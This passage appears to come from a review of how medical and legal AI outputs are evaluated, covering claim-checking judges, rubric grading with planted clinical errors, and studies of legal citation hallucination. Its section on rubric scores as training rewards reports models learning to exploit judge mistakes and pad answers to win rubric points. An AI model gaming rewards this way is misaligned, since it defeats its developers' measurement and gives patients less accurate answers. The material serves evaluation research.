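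4. Two stronger models, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, scored the remaining pairs. A pair entered the training set if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point of it. The shared score became the label, together with one agreeing model's explanation.

About 38% of the resulting pairs show agreement, 36% are neutral and 25% show contradiction. Jin and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to reproduce the explanations and scores. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

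0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − label|),

which is 1 for an exact match and −1 for a score at the opposite end of the scale. The second stage added less than 0.01 to average accuracy, so nearly all the gain came from imitating the three larger models.

The test combines SciFact with four other biomedical datasets, two of which consist of yes/no questions rewritten as claims. Each of the 14,274 claim-abstract pairs is labeled according to whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not contain enough information. None of the test examples were used for training.

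| Judge | Average accuracy over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.515 |
| Med-V1, from Llama 3.2 3B | 0.728 |
| Med-V1, from Qwen2.5 3B | 0.732 |
| Large models, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5 | 0.717 to 0.736 |

The average gives SciFact's 340 pairs as much weight as the 9,106 pairs of MedAESQA, the largest dataset. The resulting standard error of about 0.007 is too large to distinguish Med-V1 from the large models, but small enough to show a clear gain over its own base models. About 8% of the test articles also appear in the training data, but this overlap does not explain the gain, because removing those articles lowers the two Med-V1 averages only to 0.727 and 0.726.

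### Field training and task training

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate two kinds of training that a specialized judge can have. Field training gives a model medical texts or medical questions to learn from. Task training gives it examples of the check itself, each with a claim, an abstract and a verdict. UltraMedical had field training, while Med-V1 had task training on medical material. A model can learn a lot of medicine without learning to distinguish partial support from no support.

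Earlier results fit this explanation. On MedHallu, UltraMedical was no more accurate than the general-purpose Llama when the source was not provided, and less accurate when it was. After MedVAL's task training, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed MedGemma 27B, which had been trained only on the medical field.

Med-V1's training pairs were both medical and examples of the task, so its results don't prove the point. Separating the two effects would take at least two more versions of the same base model, which Jin and colleagues did not train. One would learn from 1.5 million claims paired with general articles, and the other from a similar amount of medical text with no claim checking in it.

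SciFive-MedNLI, one of Wang and colleagues' models, does not fit the simple version of the explanation. It was trained on MedNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another in a patient's notes. Although this is a medical checking task, the model's kappa was only 0.26 and 0.19. Task training may therefore help only when the training examples resemble the later work. A sentence from a clinical note is very different from several abstracts of 200 or 300 words each, so there can be domain shift even between two medical checking tasks.

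SciFive dates from 2021, and its age may explain its results more than its training does. Neither age nor size can explain Med-V1's gain, because each judge is compared with the model it started from. Size could, however, explain some of the poor scores in MedCite. The general-purpose models with three billion parameters were also weak checkers without task training, so the low kappa of JSL-MedPhi2-2.7B may have nothing to do with medicine.

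Differences in how well the models follow prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. Wang and colleagues found that extra instructions seemed to confuse UltraMedical. Its accuracy on BioASQ yes/no questions fell from 74.9% when it answered from retrieved papers to 63.4% when the prompt also asked for citations, while Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. UltraMedical's poor agreement with the doctors on single citations, where the prompt offers three options, could reflect trouble with instructions more than poor medical judgment. Med-V1's training covered the answer format and the five-point scale as well as the task, which may explain some of its advantage over the base models.

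There is strong evidence that task training on medical claims greatly improves small judges when the test data resembles the training data. The evidence that field training adds little to grounded detection is weaker because it comes from a few matched pairs of models, most of them small.

### A check in Chinese, without a source

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*, tested 20 models on Chinese medical texts, mostly from an unpublished medical encyclopedia and from online consultations. Three licensed medical professionals marked the errors. The final set has 2,116 texts, half correct and half with one error. Each model has to decide whether a text contains an error and then locate it. The main test is closed-book.

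Among the models, the medical model XiaoYi was best at locating errors, with an F1 of 0.686. The best general-purpose model scored 0.679, and the professionals scored 0.701. XiaoYi's lead is weak evidence that medical training helps, partly because XiaoYi is a product of the company that employs He and colleagues. Their selection of hard texts also slightly favoured XiaoYi, because they removed every text that seven of its general-purpose competitors had all classified correctly.

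Two smaller medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and II-Medical-8B, scored between 0.21 and 0.29. Every open general-purpose model in the main comparison has at least 32 billion parameters, so these low scores don't show that medical training hurts performance.

A smaller experiment is more informative because it starts from one base model. Both fine-tuned versions learned from only 1,000 examples.

| Model | Further training | F1, does the text contain an error? | F1, where is the error? |
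|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every text | | 0.667 | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0.599 | 0.444 |
| m1-32B-1K | Medical questions and answers | 0.635 | 0.508 |
| s1.1-32B | General reasoning problems | 0.594 | 0.311 |

None of the three classifies texts better than a constant answer would. The score in the last column is harder to inflate by flagging everything, because the judge must also mark the right words. Field training improved that score, even though the medical examples were questions to answer and not texts to check. This limits the case against field training. In closed-book detection, training that improves a judge's medical knowledge or reasoning can make it a better checker, but UltraMedical's result on MedHallu without a source shows that it doesn't always.

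Retrieved texts can partly replace training in the field. The general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.605 on locating errors without retrieval and 0.682 with three retrieved texts, about the same as XiaoYi without retrieval under the same prompt (0.676). However, He and colleagues retrieved those texts from the pool that also supplied the test items, so DeepSeek-R1 may sometimes have received a text closely related to the one it was checking. With medical journals and clinical guidelines as the sources, it scored only 0.622.

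Many of the models also flagged too many correct texts as containing errors, which He and colleagues call "over-criticism". DeepSeek-R1's recall of 0.91 and precision of 0.55 imply that it flagged about 75% of the correct texts, and a version in which several agents discussed each text flagged about 83%. The researchers repeated the test on an English translation with two general-purpose models, whose F1 for locating errors rose by 2 and 5 points. Language therefore has some effect on the scores, but the researchers did not test the medical models in English, so it is uncertain whether the comparison between medical and general-purpose models would be the same in that language.

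### How ambiguous labels limit measurable accuracy

Models as different as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 scored within two points of each other on Jin and colleagues' five datasets. The models may be equally good, or errors in the labels may hide a difference between them. If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores about 90%, and a judge that repeats the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

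To measure how much trained readers differ on this task, Jin and colleagues had three annotators with biomedical training each score the same 100 pairs from the synthetic training data on the five-point scale. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus.

| Source of the label | Matches the consensus, five-point scale | Matches the consensus, three categories |
|---|---|---|
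| Annotator 1 | 54 of 100 | 73–78 of 100 for the three annotators |
| Annotator 2 | 57 | |
| Annotator 3 | 69 | |
| Synthetic label from three models | 74 | 87 |

The sample favours the models because it contains only pairs that had already passed the agreement filter, which excluded the cases that divided the models most. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models label better than people do. It also provides little evidence about the value of combining three models, because Llama 3.3 70B alone matched the consensus on 73 pairs.

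The annotators' scores are more useful for estimating the highest score a test allows. If the consensus is right and a benchmark takes its labels from one of these annotators, a perfect judge would score between 73% and 78% with three categories. The large models scored about the same on the five datasets. Other people labeled those datasets under different rules, so the highest achievable score on them is unknown, but it may be well below 100%.

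Two annotators reviewed Med-V1's apparent errors, examining 100 disagreements between each judge and the official labels. In 68 cases for one judge and 71 for the other, they found that the judge's verdict was also acceptable or that the claim was defective. One claim lists four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, but the abstract covers only two. Med-V1 rated this as partial agreement, which is scored as support, while the official label is neutral. This is concept shift, because Med-V1 and the official labels apply different standards for support.

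If those proportions held for all of Med-V1's disagreements, its true error rate would be 8% or 9%, not 27%. That estimate is generous because the annotators could see the judge's reasoning, which may have persuaded them, and they did not look for cases where the judge and the official label were both wrong. The sample also included 20 errors from each dataset, regardless of how many errors each one had.

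The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers in language processing and AI checked citations in machine-written reports. They agreed with a model judge 69% of the time on whether the evidence fully supported a claim, and 75% on whether a given citation supported it. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75% and 81%, respectively. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not.

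Better labels would help with some of these cases, but others have no single right answer until someone states what the claim means and how much support is enough. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that fact-checking in medicine should be an interactive exchange instead of an end-to-end process that issues a verdict.

### Auditing clinical guidelines

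An imperfect judge can still be useful for finding a few serious errors in a very large collection. Jin and colleagues applied Med-V1 to 6,152 clinical practice guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cite a single source and compared each with the title and abstract of the cited paper. Med-V1 marked about 1,600 pairs as partial contradictions and 1,100 as strong ones, together about 5% of the total.

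Two annotators then checked 100 of the flagged citations, 50 of each kind, and found that 32 were real misattributions. The other 68 included mistakes by Med-V1, badly formed claims, and abstracts too short to settle the matter. Seventeen of the 32 misattributions concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline reports better physical function 12 weeks after knee replacement in patients who exercised before surgery, but the small trial it cites found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

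Precision is only 32%, even with a false positive rate of about 3%, because real contradictions are rare in published guidelines. With a sample of 100, the true precision could plausibly be from 23% to 42%, or roughly 600 to 1,100 real misattributions among the 2,700 flags. An editor would have to read about three flagged citations to find one real problem, far fewer than in an unaided search. Recall in this audit is unknown because nobody checked a sample of the citations that Med-V1 passed.

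The audit also casts doubt on another result. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to check citations in GPT-4o and GPT-5's answers to 40 medical questions. They counted a citation as a hallucination if the paper existed but Med-V1 found neither partial nor full support in it. With ordinary citation styles, the rate was 43% to 56% for GPT-4o and 45% to 53% for GPT-5. Med-V1 found support for 54% of the citations in the guidelines, so the same rule would count the other 46% as hallucinations.

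Expert committees are unlikely to misattribute nearly half their citations, so many of the relevant findings probably appear only in the full papers, which Med-V1 was not given. If so, the rates of unsupported citations for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also too high, though comparing citation formats may still be informative. When the prompt asked for PubMed identification numbers, every number led to a real article, but Med-V1 found no support for the claims in 96% of the articles GPT-4o cited and 86% of those GPT-5 cited. Checking only whether the cited articles exist would not have flagged any of these citations.

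## Rubric grading of medical answers with planted errors

The judges in the previous section had an abstract to compare with each claim. Most answers to patients' questions cite no sources, so researchers often give the judge a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria that experts write for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the marks add up to a score. These scores are now a common measure of medical models, and some developers train models on them. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford planted clinically important errors in answers and found that the scores usually stayed the same.

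### HealthBench and its criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to Warner and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points.

Suppose a patient reports chest pain, and a rubric gives 8 points for advice to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −6 for advice to wait until morning. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 8 out of a possible 12, or 0.67. If it also recommends ten times the right dose of aspirin, it still scores 0.67, because no criterion covers the dose.

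About 14% of the criteria in HealthBench's rubrics come from a set of 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many questions. Physicians wrote each of the others for a single question. HealthBench Professional, added in 2026, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' own queries. Its rubrics average 2.2 criteria per question, compared with 11.5 in the Oxford group's HealthBench sample.

A judge can agree more closely with experts when it grades answers on yes/no criteria than when it gives a single overall score. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, a judge with yes/no criteria reached a kappa of 0.787 with a panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for a judge that scored answers as a whole.

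### Agreement between the judge and physicians

OpenAI had physicians mark answers against HealthBench's consensus criteria to check the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these 60,896 marks, which 186 physicians gave to 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, and one that randomly answered "met" 77% of the time would score 0.50. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on 3,000 combinations and obtained 0.707.

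The judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians and 0.572 to 0.706 between the judge and physicians. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, agreement on 52 of the original cases was slightly lower between the judges and physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than between physicians (0.728).

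Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in marks to the individual physician, so very little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer.

These figures show that GPT-4.1 applies a given criterion roughly as a physician would, but they don't measure whether the criteria cover the errors that models make. *When Rubrics Fail*, the Oxford study, tests that coverage.

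### Thirteen kinds of planted error

The researchers took 13 error types from published work on medical language models and revised them with a clinical panel. The last column of the table comes from a later review in which clinicians judged whether each planted error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

| Error type | What is wrong with the answer | Reviews saying it could change care |
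|---|---|---|
| Dosage error | Right drug, but wrong dose, frequency or timing | 100% |
| Threshold error | Right action, but wrong cut-off or target, such as a blood pressure goal | 100% |
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs medical attention | 100% |
| Treatment error | Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94% |
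| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Draws the wrong diagnosis from the information given | 78% |
| Over-triage | Urges immediate care for a minor problem | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a diagnosis that would need further tests | 72% |
| Overconfidence | Presents an uncertain diagnosis or outcome as certain | 67% |
| Overgeneralization | Applies a finding to people it does not cover | 67% |
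| Failure to seek information | Does not ask for facts or tests it needs | 56% |
| Invented evidence | Cites a study, statistic or guideline that does not exist | 50% |

Each planted error went through the following steps.

1. OpenAI's o3 answers the benchmark question.
2. Two other models decide independently which error types the answer could contain. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a dose. The error type goes forward only if both models agree.
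3. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, adds one error of that type and leaves the rest of the answer alone. It does not see the rubric.
4. A program checks the size of the edit. A dosage error may replace no more than six tokens, while a treatment error may replace up to 90.
5. A judge checks that the error is of the right type and clinically relevant. An answer that fails either check gets one more attempt before the researchers discard it.
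6. The benchmark's usual judge scores the original and the altered answer separately, criterion by criterion.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the edit highlighted, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews they said that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the altered answer recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Both reviewers said that this error could change the child's diagnosis or management, because in children aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition.

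The two reviewers gave the same answer for 69% of the pairs. They agreed on only 36% of the pairs involving invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses or over-triage, which is below the 55% or so expected if two people answered independently with the same rate of yes answers. They agreed on 84% of the pairs for the other nine types. The review is therefore much stronger evidence that a wrong dose matters than that an invented citation attached to a true statement does. Each type had only nine pairs, so the percentages for individual types are rough.

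### Paired AUROC

The study compares each original answer with its own altered version. If Sᵢ⁺ is the rubric score of the original in pair i and Sᵢ⁻ is the score of the altered version, then

paired AUROC = (1/N) × Σ [1 if Sᵢ⁺ > Sᵢ⁻; ½ if Sᵢ⁺ = Sᵢ⁻; 0 if Sᵢ⁺ < Sᵢ⁻].

In an example with three pairs, the first original answer scores 0.80 and its altered version 0.60, which counts as 1. In the second pair, both score 0.70, which counts as ½. In the third, the original scores 0.40 and the altered answer 0.45, which counts as 0. The paired AUROC is 1.5/3, or 0.5, the chance level. It would also be 0.5 if all three pairs tied, so the share of ties is needed to distinguish a rubric whose scores never change when errors are planted from one whose scores change at random.

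Unlike ordinary AUROC, the paired version compares only answers to the same question, so differences in rubric strictness between questions do not affect it.

### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

The third benchmark in the table, LiveMedBench, takes its questions from real cases posted online.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
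|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks, and some of the remaining differences are noise in the marking. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 mark the same HealthBench pairs again on another day, the outcome changed in 13% of them. If noise favours each version equally often, it accounts for about as many wins for the original answer as for the altered one. Excluding those wins leaves roughly 20% of HealthBench pairs, and 3% of HealthBench Professional pairs, in which the error lowered the score.

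Changing the judge model helped only a little. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three are general-purpose judges, so the study does not show whether a specialized judge would do better with the same rubrics.

The next table gives paired AUROC by error type. The second column shows how often a HealthBench rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a majority vote of three models. The table omits failure to seek information, which has only six HealthBench pairs.

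| Error type | No relevant criterion | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 24% | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.531 |
| Treatment error | 45% | 0.774 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Missed contraindication | 47% | 0.761 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Over-triage | 47% | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.512 |
| Omission | 35% | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.535 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 41% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
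| Overgeneralization | 64% | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Dosage error | 72% | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Overconfidence | 79% | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Additional diagnosis | 80% | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Threshold error | 88% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Invented evidence | 95% | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.506 |

Every reviewer who saw a dosage or threshold error said that it could change the patient's care, yet rubric grading does not catch either type at a rate clearly above chance on any of the three benchmarks. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but it is much harder to foresee every dose or threshold that a model might get wrong.

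*When Rubrics Fail* concludes that coverage is the main limit on what rubrics detect. The table supports this, but coverage is not the only problem. Even the criteria about the altered content had an AUROC of only 0.609 individually. One likely reason is that the researchers counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, even if it didn't state the dose.

HealthBench questions with longer rubrics produced fewer ties between the original and altered answers but no higher AUROC, because the extra score differences favoured the altered answer nearly as often as the original. When the scores differed, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 68% with the longest.

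### What fact-checking criteria add on MedHallu

The Oxford group also tested three kinds of rubric on the 490 MedHallu pairs that make sense without their source. The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as that the answer must be medically accurate. The other two came from OpenRubrics and RubricHub, systems that write a rubric for each question. OpenRubrics is designed to produce general principles, while RubricHub's rubrics name specific facts.

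| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3-14B as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed general list | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | about 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | about 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With a general rubric, grading depends heavily on the judge's prior knowledge. Putting specific facts in the rubric largely makes up for a weaker judge. Tailoring the rubric to the question is not enough by itself, since GPT-4.1 did much worse with the tailored rubrics from OpenRubrics than with the fixed list.

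RubricHub also had access to the abstract behind each question, an unusual advantage. A small classifier that only compared the answers with that abstract did almost as well on the hard items. RubricHub's scores are therefore closer to those of grounded detection than to what a physician's rubric could achieve for a new question.

On the hard items, a model classified 79% of RubricHub's criteria as checks of a specific fact. Removing them cut GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. *When Rubrics Fail* takes this as evidence that the rubric's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers comes mostly from fact-checking criteria. But removing that many criteria will produce more ties whatever they check, and the study did not test removing the same number at random. When the scores differed, the correct answer scored higher 76% of the time,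 compared with 80% before the removal.

Comparing individual criteria gives the explanation some support. Fact-checking criteria separated the two answers 18.5% of the time, compared with 15.0% for other criteria. Among criteria that at least one answer met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely to separate the answers.

### Two remedies and what they cost

The first remedy adds a criterion worth −7 points for each of the 13 error types. With these criteria, GPT-4.1 detected 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the over-triage and 62% of the treatment errors. It almost never found most of the error types in the original answers. The exception was failure to seek information, which it found in about 45% of them.

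These criteria work only for errors that someone has foreseen, and even then they do not always work. The judge recognized 31% of the dosage errors, 17% of the threshold errors and 2% of the omissions. A criterion such as "the dose is wrong" does not include the right dose, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as in closed-book detection.

Even the 91% for invented evidence is misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of the 30 fabricated. It did the same for 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. It seems to have reacted more to the presence of a specific citation than to whether the study existed.

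The second remedy is to check claims against web search results. GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims (32 on average), turns each into a Google query, and decides whether the results support it. The researchers tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs with tied rubric scores. The extracted claims included the planted error in 88.7% of the altered answers, and GPT-4.1 flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, for an overall detection rate of about 78%. The rate was 83% for dosage errors and 61% for threshold errors, far higher than with the rubrics.

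The same check flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. According to the notes to the published results, this figure covers only the original wording of the claim that was later altered, so checking whole answers would probably flag more. Nobody verified that the originals were free of errors, so some of the flags may be correct. If they were all false alarms, then in a set of similar claims where 5% were wrong, about one flag in 15 would point to a real error.

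Better sources might reduce the false alarms, but the researchers lacked the resources to run MedScore, a medical system that splits an answer into about 170 claims. Some developers already measure factual errors separately. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a 3.5% hallucination rate for its medical model alongside a HealthBench score of 65.1.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

A gap in a rubric matters more when developers train a model on the scores. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The training then makes answer i more or less likely according to its advantage,

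Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the answer's rubric score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Two answers that differ only in a dose that no criterion mentions get the same advantage, so the training does not favour the correct one.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. To see whether higher scores meant better answers, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the medical model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited it with meeting, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The judge typically erred by accepting answers that met only half of a criterion or by treating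 implied content as stated. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric leaves out. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

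Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from how the rubrics weight their criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics and 76.1% in HealthBench. A model can earn those points by writing more, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is only correlational, since they did not test whether a different weighting would have prevented the decline. They also relied on models, not physicians, to judge correctness.

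A second experiment showed a similar split between judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's hardest questions. The score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to between 29.2% and 30.1%. Dropping criteria makes it harder for a model to exploit any single one, but it cannot penalize an error that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts, which is closer to what this problem requires.

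### How well planted errors represent natural ones

The Oxford results do not depend much on which model planted the errors. HealthBench AUROCs were 0.599, 0.608 and 0.611 with errors planted by three models. But all three models followed the same instructions and edit limits, so their errors could be unnatural in the same way. The mix of error types is also artificial, with invented evidence making up 23% of the HealthBench pairs, but giving the 12 types in the table equal weight would raise AUROC only to about 0.62.

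It is less clear whether natural errors would be easier or harder to detect. A model that misdiagnoses a patient will often also recommend the wrong tests and treatment, so a rubric has more chances to catch the mistake than it would with a single edit. But a planted error is deliberate, whereas a natural error may reflect a gap in knowledge that the judge shares. Li and colleagues warn that measures of agreement cannot reveal such shared gaps.

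Detection also depends on the answer surrounding the error. Planted errors were easier to detect in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B (AUROC 0.664), a much weaker medical model, than in those by o3 (0.608). OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were less than half as long, which explains part of the difference. Detection may therefore become harder as models write longer and better answers.

Some evidence comes from errors that nobody planted. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1's consultations had the highest rubric score, but a judge still found major errors in 14.6% of its responses and minor ones in 40.8%. These error rates are uncertain because, in an audit against physicians, the same judge recognized only 51.8% of the items that physicians had marked as present. The rates also do not show how many of the errors had already lowered the rubric score.

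A direct test would reverse the Oxford procedure. Clinicians would correct natural errors in models' answers one at a time, and the judge would score both versions. If most corrections left the score unchanged, that would show that the blind spot extends beyond planted errors. However, the test would require experts to read the answers, which error injection is designed to avoid.

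## How often AI gets legal citations wrong, and how this was established

A legal citation points to a published decision, so anyone with access to a case database can check part of it, but checking the rest takes a lawyer. Published error rates for AI range from about 1% to 88%, mainly because researchers checked different parts of the citation, and some counted errors per question, others per answer or per citation.

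### What a citation asserts

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give this example of a legal citation, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit issued the decision in 1993. It begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the relevant passage is on page 767. A lawyer who puts this citation after a statement asserts that the decision exists, that the name and page numbers are correct, and that the decision supports the statement. The citation should also record any later history, such as a reversal, so if it lists none, a reader will assume the decision still stands.

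A database lookup shows whether a cited case exists and whether its name matches the citation. For example, ChatGPT gave the citation 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that page is from *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Checking a cited page number requires a copy of the opinion with the original page breaks, and checking whether the opinion supports the claim it is cited for requires reading it.

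### Asking models about random cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic measurement, though the models it tested are now long out of date. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, none of which had a database to consult. For nine of the 14 tasks, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. On those nine, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

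The table gives error rates in per cent for some of the tasks. The prompts contained three worked examples, except for the question about a case's holding (the legal point that the case decides). For that question, the figures are rates of self-contradiction.

| Question | GPT-4, Supreme Court | GPT-4, district courts | Llama 2, Supreme Court | Llama 2, district courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
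| Which court decided it? | 0 | 83 | <1 | 87 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 27 | 95 | 100 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 92 | 88 | 99 |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85 | 74 | 99 | 100 |
| Did it affirm or reverse? | 45 | | 50 | |
| What is its central holding? | 60 | 77 | 92 | 84 |

The pooled rates mix tasks of very different difficulty. Guessing would be wrong half the time on "affirm or reverse", so both models were close to chance. The citation in the prompt shows which cases come from the Supreme Court. All the cases in the first row are real, so a model that always answered "yes" would make no errors. Dahl and colleagues found that the models tended to answer "yes" even about invented cases, except for Llama 2 when its prompt contained examples.

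The error rate also depends on the prompt. On quotations from district court cases, GPT-4's error rate was 74% when the prompt included worked examples and 0.1% when it didn't. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorized thousands of obscure opinions, so without examples it probably declined to answer, which Dahl and colleagues don't count as a hallucination.

A random case is also more obscure than the cases lawyers usually cite. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply among the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. But the models did worst on district court cases. Most federal cases begin in the district courts, and a person without a lawyer is most likely to need help there.

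### Contradictions as a sign of error

The other five tasks, including stating the central holding, had no ready-made answers to check against. Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Because two contradictory answers cannot both be true, they treat the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the hallucination rate.

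The contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of questions that produce at least one false answer. The minimum for individual answers is half as high, because one answer in each contradictory pair may be right. GPT-4's rate of 60% on Supreme Court holdings therefore means that at least 30% of its individual answers were false.

The method probably misses far more errors than it overcounts, because a model can repeat the same mistake. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation ended there. That is often wrong, since the Court sends many cases back to lower courts, but GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of these questions.

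Liu and colleagues later measured how much the method misses while preparing LePhantomCite, a test set for automatic citation checkers. They took 300 of the stated holdings, one per case, and checked each against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Under the original labels, 185 were hallucinated and 115 were not. The check found that only 42 of the 300 holdings were correct.

At least 73 (63%) of the 115 answers that passed the contradiction test were therefore wrong. The test caught at most 185 of the 258 errors in this sample, a recall of 72%. Its precision was at least 77%, even if it flagged all 42 correct answers. The overall error rate of 86% does not estimate any one model's error rate, because the sample mixes four models and Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured answers labelled "not hallucinated".

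The result matters for closed-book detection in general because several detectors look for inconsistency between a model's answers, and this one missed many errors that the model repeated consistently. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 73% of Supreme Court holdings, compared with about 14% of general questions in an earlier study with a similar method, which Dahl and colleagues cite. The gap suggests domain shift but doesn't establish it, because the questions differ in more than their field.

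### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. A tool searches a legal database, and a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved documents. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before trying all but one, so they could not pick questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice materials. 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a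 false premise.

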